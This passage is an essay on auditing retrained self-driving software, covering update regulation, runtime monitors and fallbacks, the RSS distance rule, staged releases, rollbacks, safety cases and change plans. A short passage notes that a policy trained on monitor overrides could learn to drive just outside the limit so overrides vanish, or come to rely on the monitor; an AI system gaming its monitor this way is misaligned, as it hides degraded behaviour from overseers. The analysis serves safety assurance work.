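In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told car makers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them. If an update changes approved technical characteristics, the manufacturer must first get the approval amended, and an update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall. In April 2025, the ministry also told manufacturers to update less often and to stop using customers to test unfinished driver assistance features. A mandatory national standard for software updates, similar in purpose to Regulation 156, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026.

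If a Chinese manufacturer released a model trained on takeovers, as Ren and colleagues suggest, it would have to go through this process. Filing gives the authority a list of updates and a chance to ask questions before release, which an internal decision under Regulation 156 does not. Filing doesn't replace measuring behaviour, because an accurate filing can still leave out whatever got worse. Less frequent updates make monitoring easier, because each version stays on the road long enough to accumulate evidence, but they also delay fixes for known faults.

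Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on performance in use. It covers vehicles that the government authorises as self-driving, so it would not apply to a supervised system like Tesla's. The government plans to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government must monitor their performance on the road and publish reports, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

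The British standard stays the same no matter how often the software changes, so it could serve as the fixed reference needed to detect slow drift. To use it that way, the regulator would need measurements of careful drivers, such as how much room they leave cyclists on the same kinds of road.

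## Limits that do not depend on the learned policy

Britain's planned scheme would hold every version of a self-driving car's software to the same standard. Engineers can similarly build into the car a fixed limit on what the learned policy can make it do, so that certain faults cannot cause harm whichever version is running. An auditor still has to check the limit, but doesn't have to start again after every retraining.

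### A simpler driver in reserve

In the usual design, the learned policy proposes a path, a runtime monitor checks it while the car is driving, and a fallback takes control if the path fails the check. The fallback may be a planner made of written rules, or just a command to brake in the lane. It can drive less well than the learned policy, as long as it is simple enough for engineers to verify what it will do.

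The monitor has to act while the fallback can still help. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so a handover 10 metres from a stopped lorry comes too late. The monitor should therefore let the policy continue only if the fallback could still avoid a crash at the next check, even if the policy did the worst thing it is allowed to do until then. This condition doesn't involve the policy's weights or training, so it applies unchanged after the network is retrained.

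However, a proof about the fallback covers only the situations that its engineers described. *What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the difficulty in showing that automated driving is safe comes from the open world, where developers can't foresee every situation. This difficulty affects conventionally programmed systems as well as learned ones.

### Two systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

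Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA describe a version of this design in the CLA. The car's city driving assistant, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model does the core driving, and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Turing Post notes that "Halos" can mean either this safety stack or NVIDIA's whole safety programme, which also covers hardware and development processes. A certificate for part of Halos may therefore not cover the monitor.

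Accounts differ on how the car chooses between the two systems. In a product brief for Halos in general, NVIDIA (2025) shows the end-to-end model's plan passing through safety guardrails, after which the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback plan from a modular stack. TechInformed reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a choice based on confidence, in which a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when confidence is low. According to heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, the end-to-end model supplies ideas and the classical one checks them. Hogan, in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, describes hard-coded rules, such as stopping at stop signs, that the AI has to work within. George, in *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving*, reports that a Mercedes manager spoke of two AI models running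 in parallel.

These accounts could describe different parts of one system, but the differences matter for an audit. A written rule stays the same when the policy changes, whereas a confidence estimate from the learned model can change with each retraining. The estimate would also fail to trigger the handover if the model were wrong but its confidence were high. If the second system also contains learned components, the developer may retrain those too. An auditor would need to know which of these mechanisms the CLA uses, what threshold triggers a handover, and how often the fallback drives.

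It is also unclear how independent the two systems are. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks", and Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But the car in Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) had a single Orin chip and relied mainly on cameras and radar. If both systems use the same dirty camera, both may miss a cyclist whom the radar also fails to detect. The companies' staff told Response.jp that the current sensors are enough because a driver is involved. A future driverless version would add laser scanners for redundancy, and possibly two newer chips.

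Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gave the CLA its best overall score of 2025. Kani lists emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance among the functions Euro NCAP assessed. He also reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland completed a UNECE safety assessment of NVIDIA's driving software, under requirements for complex electronic systems. Neither result, as he describes them, shows whether the fallback takes over in time in city traffic. Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* points out that the partners' October 2026 announcement contained no independent safety results.

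Journalists have tried the whole system, but only on short rides. heise online reports that a pre-series car handled three situations imperfectly, though never dangerously, during 45 minutes in San Francisco. Mercedes' head of active safety told the outlet that the system had made the correct decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* describes a right turn in October 2026 that was brisk enough to make a cyclist swerve slightly around the car. If both systems were running, as the companies say, the classical one didn't prevent this.

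### A minimum following distance

A published rule is easier to examine than the CLA's guardrails. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced, defines safe distances and what a car must do when it gets too close. For one car following another, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance as

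d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder. The front car might brake as hard as b_f. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. After the cars reach the same speed, the front car is the slower one, so the gap shrinks until both are stationary.

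When used as a monitor, the rule allows for the learned policy's worst possible behaviour for ρ seconds, then relies on the fallback to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, proves this rule safe in a mathematical model of two cars driving in the same direction. For cars driving towards each other in one lane, it treats avoiding a collision as a shared responsibility.

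Take two cars at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. If the rear car reacts in half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 6, while the front car can brake at 8, the minimum distance is

13.9 + 0.25 + 69.0 − 48.2 ≈ 35 metres

If an update made the car follow at 28 metres, a gap of one second, the car would break this limit and the fallback would brake, regardless of what had caused the change. But the required distance depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

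| Change to the example | Distance that the monitor requires | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 m | 1.3 s |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 54 m | 2.0 s |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 69 m | 2.5 s |
| Front vehicle is stationary | 83 m | 3.0 s |
| Monitor overestimates the front car's speed by 10% | 25 m | 0.9 s |

If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 4 metres per second squared but the monitor is still set to 6, the monitor will allow half the following distance the car needs. An auditor therefore has to check the numbers in the rule as well as its logic.

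### What the distance rule misses

An update can change the car's driving a great deal without breaking the limit. If the average gap at 100 km/h shrank from 1.8 to 1.4 seconds, the car would follow at 39 metres instead of 50, and the monitor would still not intervene. The invented update that brakes later for pedestrians could also stay within a similar limit, as long as the car could always stop in time.

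Other faults do not involve distance. A car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle and still illegally pass a stopped school bus in the next lane, endangering children who are about to cross. Engineers could add a rule to stop for flashing red lights, but the car would then have to recognise the lights.

The distance rule also depends on perception. In the last row of the table, a modest error in the front car's speed removes 10 metres from the required distance. If perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check. A monitor with its own sensors and detection software is less likely to share the policy's mistakes, but it costs more and adds false alarms.

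Retraining can also change a monitor's behaviour without changing its code. In *Lao Siji*'s system, the frozen branch that estimates the position of the vehicle ahead can give different estimates after retraining. A distance monitor that used these estimates would brake at different moments, even though comparing its old and new files would show no change. To treat a monitor as fixed, an auditor has to confirm that its inputs are fixed as well as its code.

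### Using the learned policy only where it does better

A distance limit can prevent some crashes, but it doesn't show whether a new policy drives better than the old one. A 2023 paper by Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, takes on that problem. Their method, DCARL, starts with a default driving policy and trains another by reinforcement learning on data collected while driving. The learned policy drives only where the method estimates with confidence that it will do better than the default. In outline, the condition is

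lower bound of (V_learned − V_default) > 0

where V is a policy's expected score in the present situation. The lower bound allows for uncertainty, so a small amount of promising data isn't enough.

In an invented example, the learned policy scores 2 points better than the default on average when merging onto a motorway, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across merges. After 20 merges, the 95% lower bound is 2 − 1.645 × 10 / √20, or about −1.7, so the default continues to drive. If the average is the same after 200 merges, the bound is about +0.8 and the learned policy takes over.

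Cao and colleagues claim to guarantee that more training never worsens performance. They report that their method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They also demonstrated the vehicle at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. These tests are evidence that the method can work on a real car, but they are much weaker evidence about rare crashes, for the same reason that a small fleet's first few months of driving are.

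Any guarantee of this kind assumes that the score includes what matters and that the data resemble future driving. If the score ignores distance from cyclists, a policy can gain points for smooth merging while leaving them less room. Data from 200 merges in dry weather are weak evidence about merging on snow. A 95% bound is also sometimes wrong. If the two policies were really equal in 1,000 kinds of situation, checking each kind once would wrongly hand control to the learned policy about 50 times. Checking again after every drive would produce more errors unless the method corrected for repeated checks.

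The default policy gives an auditor one standard for judging every later version. But the guarantee is limited by how well the default drives. If the default misreads school buses, a policy that merely matches it may do so too. The set of situations in which the learned policy drives can grow as data accumulate. If a car revised this set by itself, its behaviour could change between releases, and the auditor would need a log of which policy was driving at each moment.

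A more recent method, *DTCCL*, applies a related test to whole versions of a policy before release. This makes it easier to establish which policy was driving, but the developer has to accept or reject each update as a whole.

Ren and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much performance is lost. Using the in-service version for cut-ins and bypasses, and direct imitation elsewhere, would have passed 448 scenes instead of 442. But a real car would have to recognise the kind of situation in time, and switching policies mid-manoeuvre could cause faults that neither policy has alone.

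### Releasing a version in stages

No limit catches every problem, so developers often release a new version to a small group first. Mercedes plans to offer its city driving system to selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich from the end of 2026. Orders would open in the first half of 2027, and suitably equipped cars could receive the feature over the air, according to dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026).

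Reports disagree about the system's American release. La Rocco wrote in October that the system had already launched in North America, while Hogan reported in November that beta testing was about to begin in California, with a wider release in the spring. In China, according to heise online, Mercedes works with a different software company, Momenta, so a good record there would be weak evidence about the NVIDIA system.

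A staged release limits the number of people exposed to a fault, but the first group may not resemble later customers. A release in two southern German cities won't show how the system copes with trams in Amsterdam. Because the first group drives relatively little, detecting a moderate rise in crashes could take more than a year, even with 5% of a large fleet. George reports that Mercedes expects to update the system perhaps quarterly, so the next version would usually arrive before the rise was detected.

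This makes it hard to set a good stopping rule. Suppose the first group drives one million kilometres and the normal rate is 2 crashes per million. The table shows how often two possible rules would halt the release.

| Rule | Update that changes nothing | Update that doubles the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 3 crashes | 32% | 76% |
| Stop after 5 crashes | 5% | 37% |

The stricter rule would halt almost a third of harmless updates, and the looser one would miss most of the bad ones. Developers therefore also need rules based on more frequent events, such as hard braking or takeovers. Takeovers may be harder to count in the Mercedes, because the driver can steer without fully disengaging the system. A rule that counted only full takeovers would miss these corrections.

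A single event can also justify stopping if engineers can reproduce it and find its cause. Nolte and colleagues argue that evidence that risk was underestimated must lead to a new assessment and the necessary updates, and that in severe cases the developer should be able to ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem. A robotaxi developer would do this by suspending the service, and the developer of a supervised system by switching off the feature and leaving customers to drive.

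### Returning to the previous version

Restoring the previous version is often quicker than developing a fix, and that version's behaviour is better known. But restoring it brings back any faults the update repaired. If the update stopped the car from running red lights but made it brake too late for pedestrians, neither version is a good choice, and the developer may have to disable the feature until a third version is ready.

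Drivers may also have adapted to the newer version. If it began braking half a second earlier at 50 km/h, then after a rollback braking starts about 7 metres closer to the obstacle, and a driver who has learned to expect the earlier braking might wait for it. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, and a clear message to the driver would be an easy precaution.

The rest of the car may also have changed. An old planner might receive a new map, or work with a new perception system that nobody tested it with. A similar mismatch caused Waymo's school-bus fault. Before offering a rollback, a developer should test the exact combination of software the cars would run, and keep any security fixes released since the earlier version.

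For a while, the fleet will contain cars that never received the update, cars that still have it, and cars that have reverted to the earlier version. The first and last groups run the same policy, but their drivers have had different experiences, so an auditor shouldn't combine their takeover rates without checking that they are similar. Observers also can't reliably identify a car's version by watching it drive. heise online observed two Mercedes test vehicles with identical software and sensors that used different strategies for changing lanes.

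### How tight the limit should be

A tight monitor makes auditing easier because more of the safety argument rests on a component that rarely changes. It also overrides more good driving. Suppose a policy's following gaps at 100 km/h are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. A 35-metre minimum would then override about 9% of them, and a 69-metre minimum about 96%. In dense traffic, other drivers also tend to move into a 69-metre gap, and each cut-in breaks the limit again. The car then brakes repeatedly, which irritates its occupants and may endanger the vehicle behind.

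A developer can respond by loosening the limit, which leaves more behaviour to test after each update. It can also add exceptions, but a monitor with dozens of exceptions is harder to verify. If the developer revises the exceptions with every release, the auditor has to check the monitor each time as well as the policy.

Overrides also help auditors detect drift. If the monitor, its inputs and the mix of roads stay the same, a rise from 20 to 30 overrides per 10,000 kilometres shows that the new policy reaches the limit more often. They could notice this well before any increase in crashes.

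That signal becomes less reliable if the developer trains on the overrides. Mercedes already trains on drivers' interventions. People analyse the recordings, and NVIDIA's software simulates many variations of each incident for further training, according to heise online. A developer could do the same with the monitor's overrides. If many of them were unnecessary, the next policy could learn to brake unnecessarily. It could also learn to follow at 36 metres, just outside a 35-metre limit, so that overrides became rare even though the car always drove close to the limit.

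A policy can also come to depend on the monitor. If the monitor stays on during training and the policy loses points only for crashes, it gains little by braking on its own. Its driving could then deteriorate without changing the crash rate until perception failed or somebody loosened the monitor's limit. Kenny and colleagues' cyclist case shows how rule-based systems can hide a planner's weakness. To find such a weakness, the developer can run each new policy in simulation with the monitor switched off. The training recordings should also show whether the policy, the fallback or a person was driving at each moment.

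## Safety cases and change plans agreed in advance

A runtime monitor limits the harm that a bad update can do, but the car can still drive worse within the limit, so somebody has to decide before each release whether the evidence for the new version is good enough. There are two main proposals for making this decision. In one, the developer revises a safety case with every change. In the other, an authority approves a plan that describes future changes and the tests they must pass, and the developer can then release any update that follows the plan.

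### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car gives way to pedestrians when it turns left". The evidence might be the results of 1,000 simulated turns, and the argument is the reasoning that connects those results to the claim. The developer divides each broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can confirm each one directly.

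In a modular system, the developer can divide the left-turn claim into detecting the pedestrian, predicting where they will walk, planning to stop and braking in time. This works less well for an end-to-end model, whose planning branch may not use the list of detected pedestrians. The developer could instead divide the claim by situation, such as daylight, rain or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. But nobody can list every situation, so the developer must also explain why the tested ones are enough.

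Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use "assurance uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether such an argument is complete and valid, and whether it will stay valid as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change. They consider only machine learning for specific tasks and leave out end-to-end applications, which they say need much more research and public debate. Their proposals therefore fit a learned planner like Woven Planet's better than they fit Tesla's network.

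### Which evidence survives an update

Test results from an earlier version of a driving policy may not support claims about an updated one. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning makes earlier validation of a model obsolete because it changes the model's weights. However, much of a safety case concerns parts of the car other than the model. The table shows what might happen to the evidence if a developer retrained only the planner.

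| Evidence | After the planner is retrained |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the brakes | Still valid |
| Proof of a monitor's distance rule | Still valid if the monitor's inputs are unchanged |
| Tests of pedestrian detection | Still valid if the perception system is unchanged |
| Comparisons of the simulator with real driving | Valid for the situations compared, but the new planner may reach others |
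| Closed-loop tests of the planner | Needs repeating |
| Kilometres driven without a serious incident | Describes only the old version |
| Study of how drivers supervise the car | Doubtful, because drivers may react differently to the new driving |

A long service record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a learned policy than for most car parts. Nouri and colleagues describe "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a component's performance over time. Such an argument suits a brake controller that has not changed for five years, but if the developer replaces a policy every two months, most of its record stops applying with each release.

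*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses the term "evolution-time assurance" for preserving or restoring confidence after a modification. It separates this from the evidence developers gather before deployment and from checks made while the system is running. The paper develops only design-stage assurance in detail.

### Contracts between software modules

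Developers can reduce retesting by writing a contract for each module that states what the module may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees. For example, a cruise controller might guarantee a gap of at least 1.5 seconds to the car ahead in steady traffic, if the radar reports the distance to that car to within one metre. If an updated module still meets its contract, engineers don't have to re-examine every module that relies on it.

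Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues (2022), in *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates*, applied this approach to three updates of an adaptive cruise control system, using a mock-up of a car's electronics and of the server that sends the updates. They point out that developers must check each update for every affected variant of the car. Three camera types, two braking systems and four sets of options could produce 24 combinations.

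Contracts are harder to use with a learned policy. Engineers may be able to prove that a short written controller keeps its guarantee, but they can usually only test whether a large network does. A contract also covers only what somebody wrote into it. Waymo's new prediction method could have met a contract about accurate predictions and still made cars drive past school buses, because the fault came from how another feature used those predictions. Nouri and colleagues report the view that a change inside a module does not affect the safety of the whole if the contract stays intact, which is true only if the contract includes everything the other modules depend on.

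### Tying a claim to fleet data

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking their safety case against fleet data. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), they must do this with safety performance indicators and take countermeasures when an indicator shows a violation.

A safety performance indicator tests whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds, whereas an ordinary performance measure only describes how well the system does. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector, for which the share of people detected is an ordinary measure. A safety performance indicator could raise an alarm when the detector misses someone in five successive camera frames, because a claim in the safety case depends on this not happening.

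Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 left turns near pedestrians. The developer could set an alarm for 10 or more close passes in 50,000 such turns. The alarm would sound about 3% of the time if the true rate were exactly at the claimed limit, and about 93% of the time if an update tripled that rate.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains why indicators should include near misses as well as crashes. A developer's best estimate of the risk may be acceptable while its uncertainty range includes unacceptable levels of risk. The paper argues that a developer in this position must not wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

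But indicators test only the claims they are attached to. In the invented left-turn update, the car also brakes later for pedestrians on straight streets. If no indicator measures that braking, the safety case will look as sound as before. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* raises the question of how developers can know that their indicators cover the safety case, and proposes "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators work. One such measure could be the share of serious incidents that no indicator had signalled beforehand. Serious incidents are rare, so it would take a long time to collect enough of them unless the developer also counted near misses reported from outside the car.

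### Release speed and the standards

Nouri and colleagues cite an estimate that revising a safety case takes up to two weeks for a single bug fix, and longer for a new feature or a wider operational design domain. By contrast, the robotaxi developer AutoX said its simulation and hardware tests allowed it to update its software within two days. Each week, the truck developer Kodiak tests its latest build against its stable version and adopts the new build if it is significantly safer.

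If a new build is ready every week and each safety case takes two weeks, the developer is always working on two cases at once. The later one may rely on evidence from the earlier one before anybody has approved it.

Nouri and colleagues found several proposals for speeding this up, such as writing the safety case alongside the software, dividing it into modules, and automating repetitive checks. A program can confirm that the file contains a braking test for every road type, but deciding whether those tests would expose the problem takes judgement. Some evidence also can't be collected quickly. For example, a fleet needs time to make 50,000 left turns near pedestrians.

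Burton and McDermid propose another approach, which is to introduce automated systems iteratively, releasing them under tight restrictions before all the uncertainty has gone. For example, the developer might allow left turns only in daylight, learn which assumptions hold, and then extend the system to night driving. Retraining complicates this, because the daylight record that justified driving at night may belong to a version no longer in the cars. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a later paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) claim only that a combination of extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" to reducing the gaps in assurance.

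Two recent documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to updates. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and requires developers to compile an assurance argument, also called a safety case. Locherer and colleagues explain that if an indicator shows a claim to be false, the developer has to look for the cause or repeat the safety analysis, which may lead to an update. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems, but not supervised systems like Tesla's. Nouri and colleagues mention that safety experts hope to make room in both documents for faster development.

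Neither document seems to limit how much a retrained policy's behaviour may change. An older standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any component failing, such as a camera blinded by glare. Burton and McDermid note that the standard gives no guidance on setting numerical limits for the risk from such hazards in unknown situations. The developer therefore has to choose and defend its own limits.

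### The medical-device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software. A manufacturer must generally submit a new application if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to avoid this for changes that follow a plan the agency has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what such a plan should contain for AI software. It has three parts:

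- a description of the planned changes and the performance expected after them
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-rays from two types of scanner, and its manufacturer plans to retrain it for a third. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of fractures in images from the third scanner without performing worse on the other two. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. FDA recommends that the test data never be used in training and that they generally come from different sites than the training data (here, different hospitals).

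Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that a change plan should cover a "limited number" of specific modifications within the device's intended use. Changes outside the plan still need a new submission, and the manufacturer has to assess the effects of the planned changes individually and together, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that its provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act's general definition of the term also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment, so a model that engineers retrain in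 batches could also avoid a new one.

However, Article 43 does not apply to type-approved cars. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to products covered by certain EU laws, including the vehicle regulation under which RDW approved Tesla's system. Instead, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes future rules under those vehicle laws. These requirements include risk management, data and documentation, but not Article 43's treatment of planned changes. Nouri and colleagues cite the Act's article on risk management as a reason to monitor automated cars, but that article can apply to type-approved cars only through such future rules. A change plan for cars would therefore need its own basis in vehicle law.

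### What a plan could allow a driving policy to change

There seems to be no published plan of this kind for a learned driving policy. The main difficulty is naming the changes in advance. A goal such as "improve unprotected left turns" doesn't describe everything that retraining will do, because a single retraining can affect turns, lane changes and braking at once. The X-ray program gives one answer for each image, which doctors can check against a known diagnosis, but a driving policy's actions change the situations it meets next.

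A plan could instead list the situations in which driving may change and require the new version to match the old one elsewhere, within stated limits. For the left-turn update, it could let the car accept smaller gaps in oncoming traffic, down to a fixed minimum. For pedestrians on straight streets, it could let the failure rate rise by at most 0.5 percentage points and braking start at most 0.1 seconds later.

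The developer should have to show that any decline is smaller than the limit, rather than merely fail to find one. If both versions drive through the same n scenes, a rough 95% upper bound on the increase in the failure rate is

(b − c) / n + 1.645 · √(b + c) / n

where b is the number of scenes that only the new version fails and c is the number that only the old version fails. With 2,000 scenes, 12 new failures and 10 repairs, the bound is 0.49 percentage points, so the update narrowly meets the limit. With 200 scenes, one new failure and one repair, the bound is about 1.2 points. That update would not qualify, even though the failure rate hadn't changed, because the test was too small to rule out a decline.

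To catch slow drift, the plan should also require comparing each update with the version the authority first approved. Otherwise, ten updates that each delay braking by 0.1 seconds could together delay it by a second. US medical device law has a related safeguard. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan.

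These limits cover only the side effects that somebody thought to measure. To look for others, the developer could run both versions on a large random sample of ordinary driving and group the moments when their driving plans differ. If many of the differences were unrelated to left turns, the update would fall outside the agreed change plan until the authority had reviewed it.

A plan that allows no decline in any category of driving might send most updates back to the authority. Ren and colleagues' five alternatives to their full method all did worse in at least one category, although some of the declines were small enough to be chance. A looser plan would require fewer reviews, but it would also let more real declines through.

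### The audit file for one left-turn update

The table shows what an audit file for the left-turn update could contain. All the entries are invented. A scene counts as gained if only the new version passes it, and as lost if only the old version does.

| Entry | What the file records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Hesitate less at unprotected left turns, without changing other driving |
| Data and origin | 4,200 takeovers at left turns from customers' cars; 9,000 recordings of human drivers turning left; 60,000 older recordings |
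| Labels for the takeovers | The driver's own path for 2,700; a path chosen by a scoring network for 1,500, of which staff checked 300 |
| Training settings | Starting version, parts of the network retrained, training code, numerical settings and random seed |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the new weights, with the versions of the perception system, map and monitor used in the tests |
| First candidate | Left turns: 90 of 1,000 scenes gained, 8 lost. Pedestrians on straight streets: 10 of 2,000 gained, 12 lost; braking starts 0.5 seconds later |
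| Second candidate, trained without 640 of the human recordings | Left turns: 71 gained, 9 lost. Pedestrians on straight streets: 11 gained, 10 lost; braking starts 0.02 seconds later |
| Known limits | Few test scenes with trams and none with snow |
| Approver | A named person, the date, and the reasons for rejecting the first candidate and accepting the second |
| Cars | Each car's identification number, installation time and previous version |
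| Withdrawal | Return to the previous version after 10 close passes in 50,000 left turns near pedestrians, or after a collision that engineers can reproduce |

UN Regulation 156 already requires records of an update's purpose and of the software versions it covers. This file also records where the behaviour came from and how it changed.

The first candidate met the plan's limit on failures but exceeded the limit on braking time. A file of only passes and failures would not have shown the problem. Because the file also listed the origin of every recording, the engineers could search the human left turns and find 640 recordings with pedestrians near the far crossing. They retrained the policy without these recordings, with the other settings unchanged. The braking delay almost disappeared, which suggests that the recordings had caused it. Repeating both training runs with several random seeds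 would make this more certain, because two runs can differ by chance.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. An inspector can use it, like the checksums in Regulation 156's register, to confirm that a customer's car has the version that was tested.

The file should include the test results for rejected candidates. If an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, a developer who tries 20 such candidates has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. An approver who saw only that result would think the evidence was much stronger than it is.

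### Who sets the limits and who checks them

Critics can object that safety cases and change plans are paperwork, and that a developer can produce a complete file for an update that drives badly. A well-organised argument is not evidence that anyone tested the car properly. Waymo uses a safety case, and its August 2025 release still led cars to drive past stopped school buses. The documents are also getting easier to produce. Nouri and colleagues describe research in which a language model, GPT-4, wrote safety cases in a standard notation. The researchers gave it an "A" for its ability to work with the notation, but still called for human review of its output.

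The file is more useful if an outsider checks it. If 5% of the reported scene results were wrong, an inspector who reran 50 scenes chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. The inspector should also add scenes that the developer has never seen, because rerunning the developer's tests can't reveal failures in situations those tests don't cover.

A harder problem is that the developer may choose what counts as safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 makes the creator of the safety case responsible for defining "safe". The standard offsets this with long lists of issues to consider, but a developer can consider an issue and still choose a lenient threshold. The medical-device model does better because an authority reviews the pass marks before the manufacturer has results to defend.

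That review is limited by the authority's expertise. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of bodies able to assess AI in safety-critical systems. An authority without its own specialists may accept the developer's numbers without checking them. It could rely less on those numbers by basing some limits on measurements of careful human drivers.

Companies will also object that audit files contain trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the training data or the weights, but not against showing them to an authority under a duty of confidentiality. Locherer and colleagues report that the AI Act provides for outside assessors to access datasets and models for AI safety components in machinery. The developer could also publish a hash of the whole audit file on the day of release. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the file became evidence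 after a crash, investigators could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the file.

The public could still see how many scenes were gained and lost in each category. Competitors might learn from these counts that the car handles trams poorly, but people about to drive it in a city with trams, such as Amsterdam, would learn this too.
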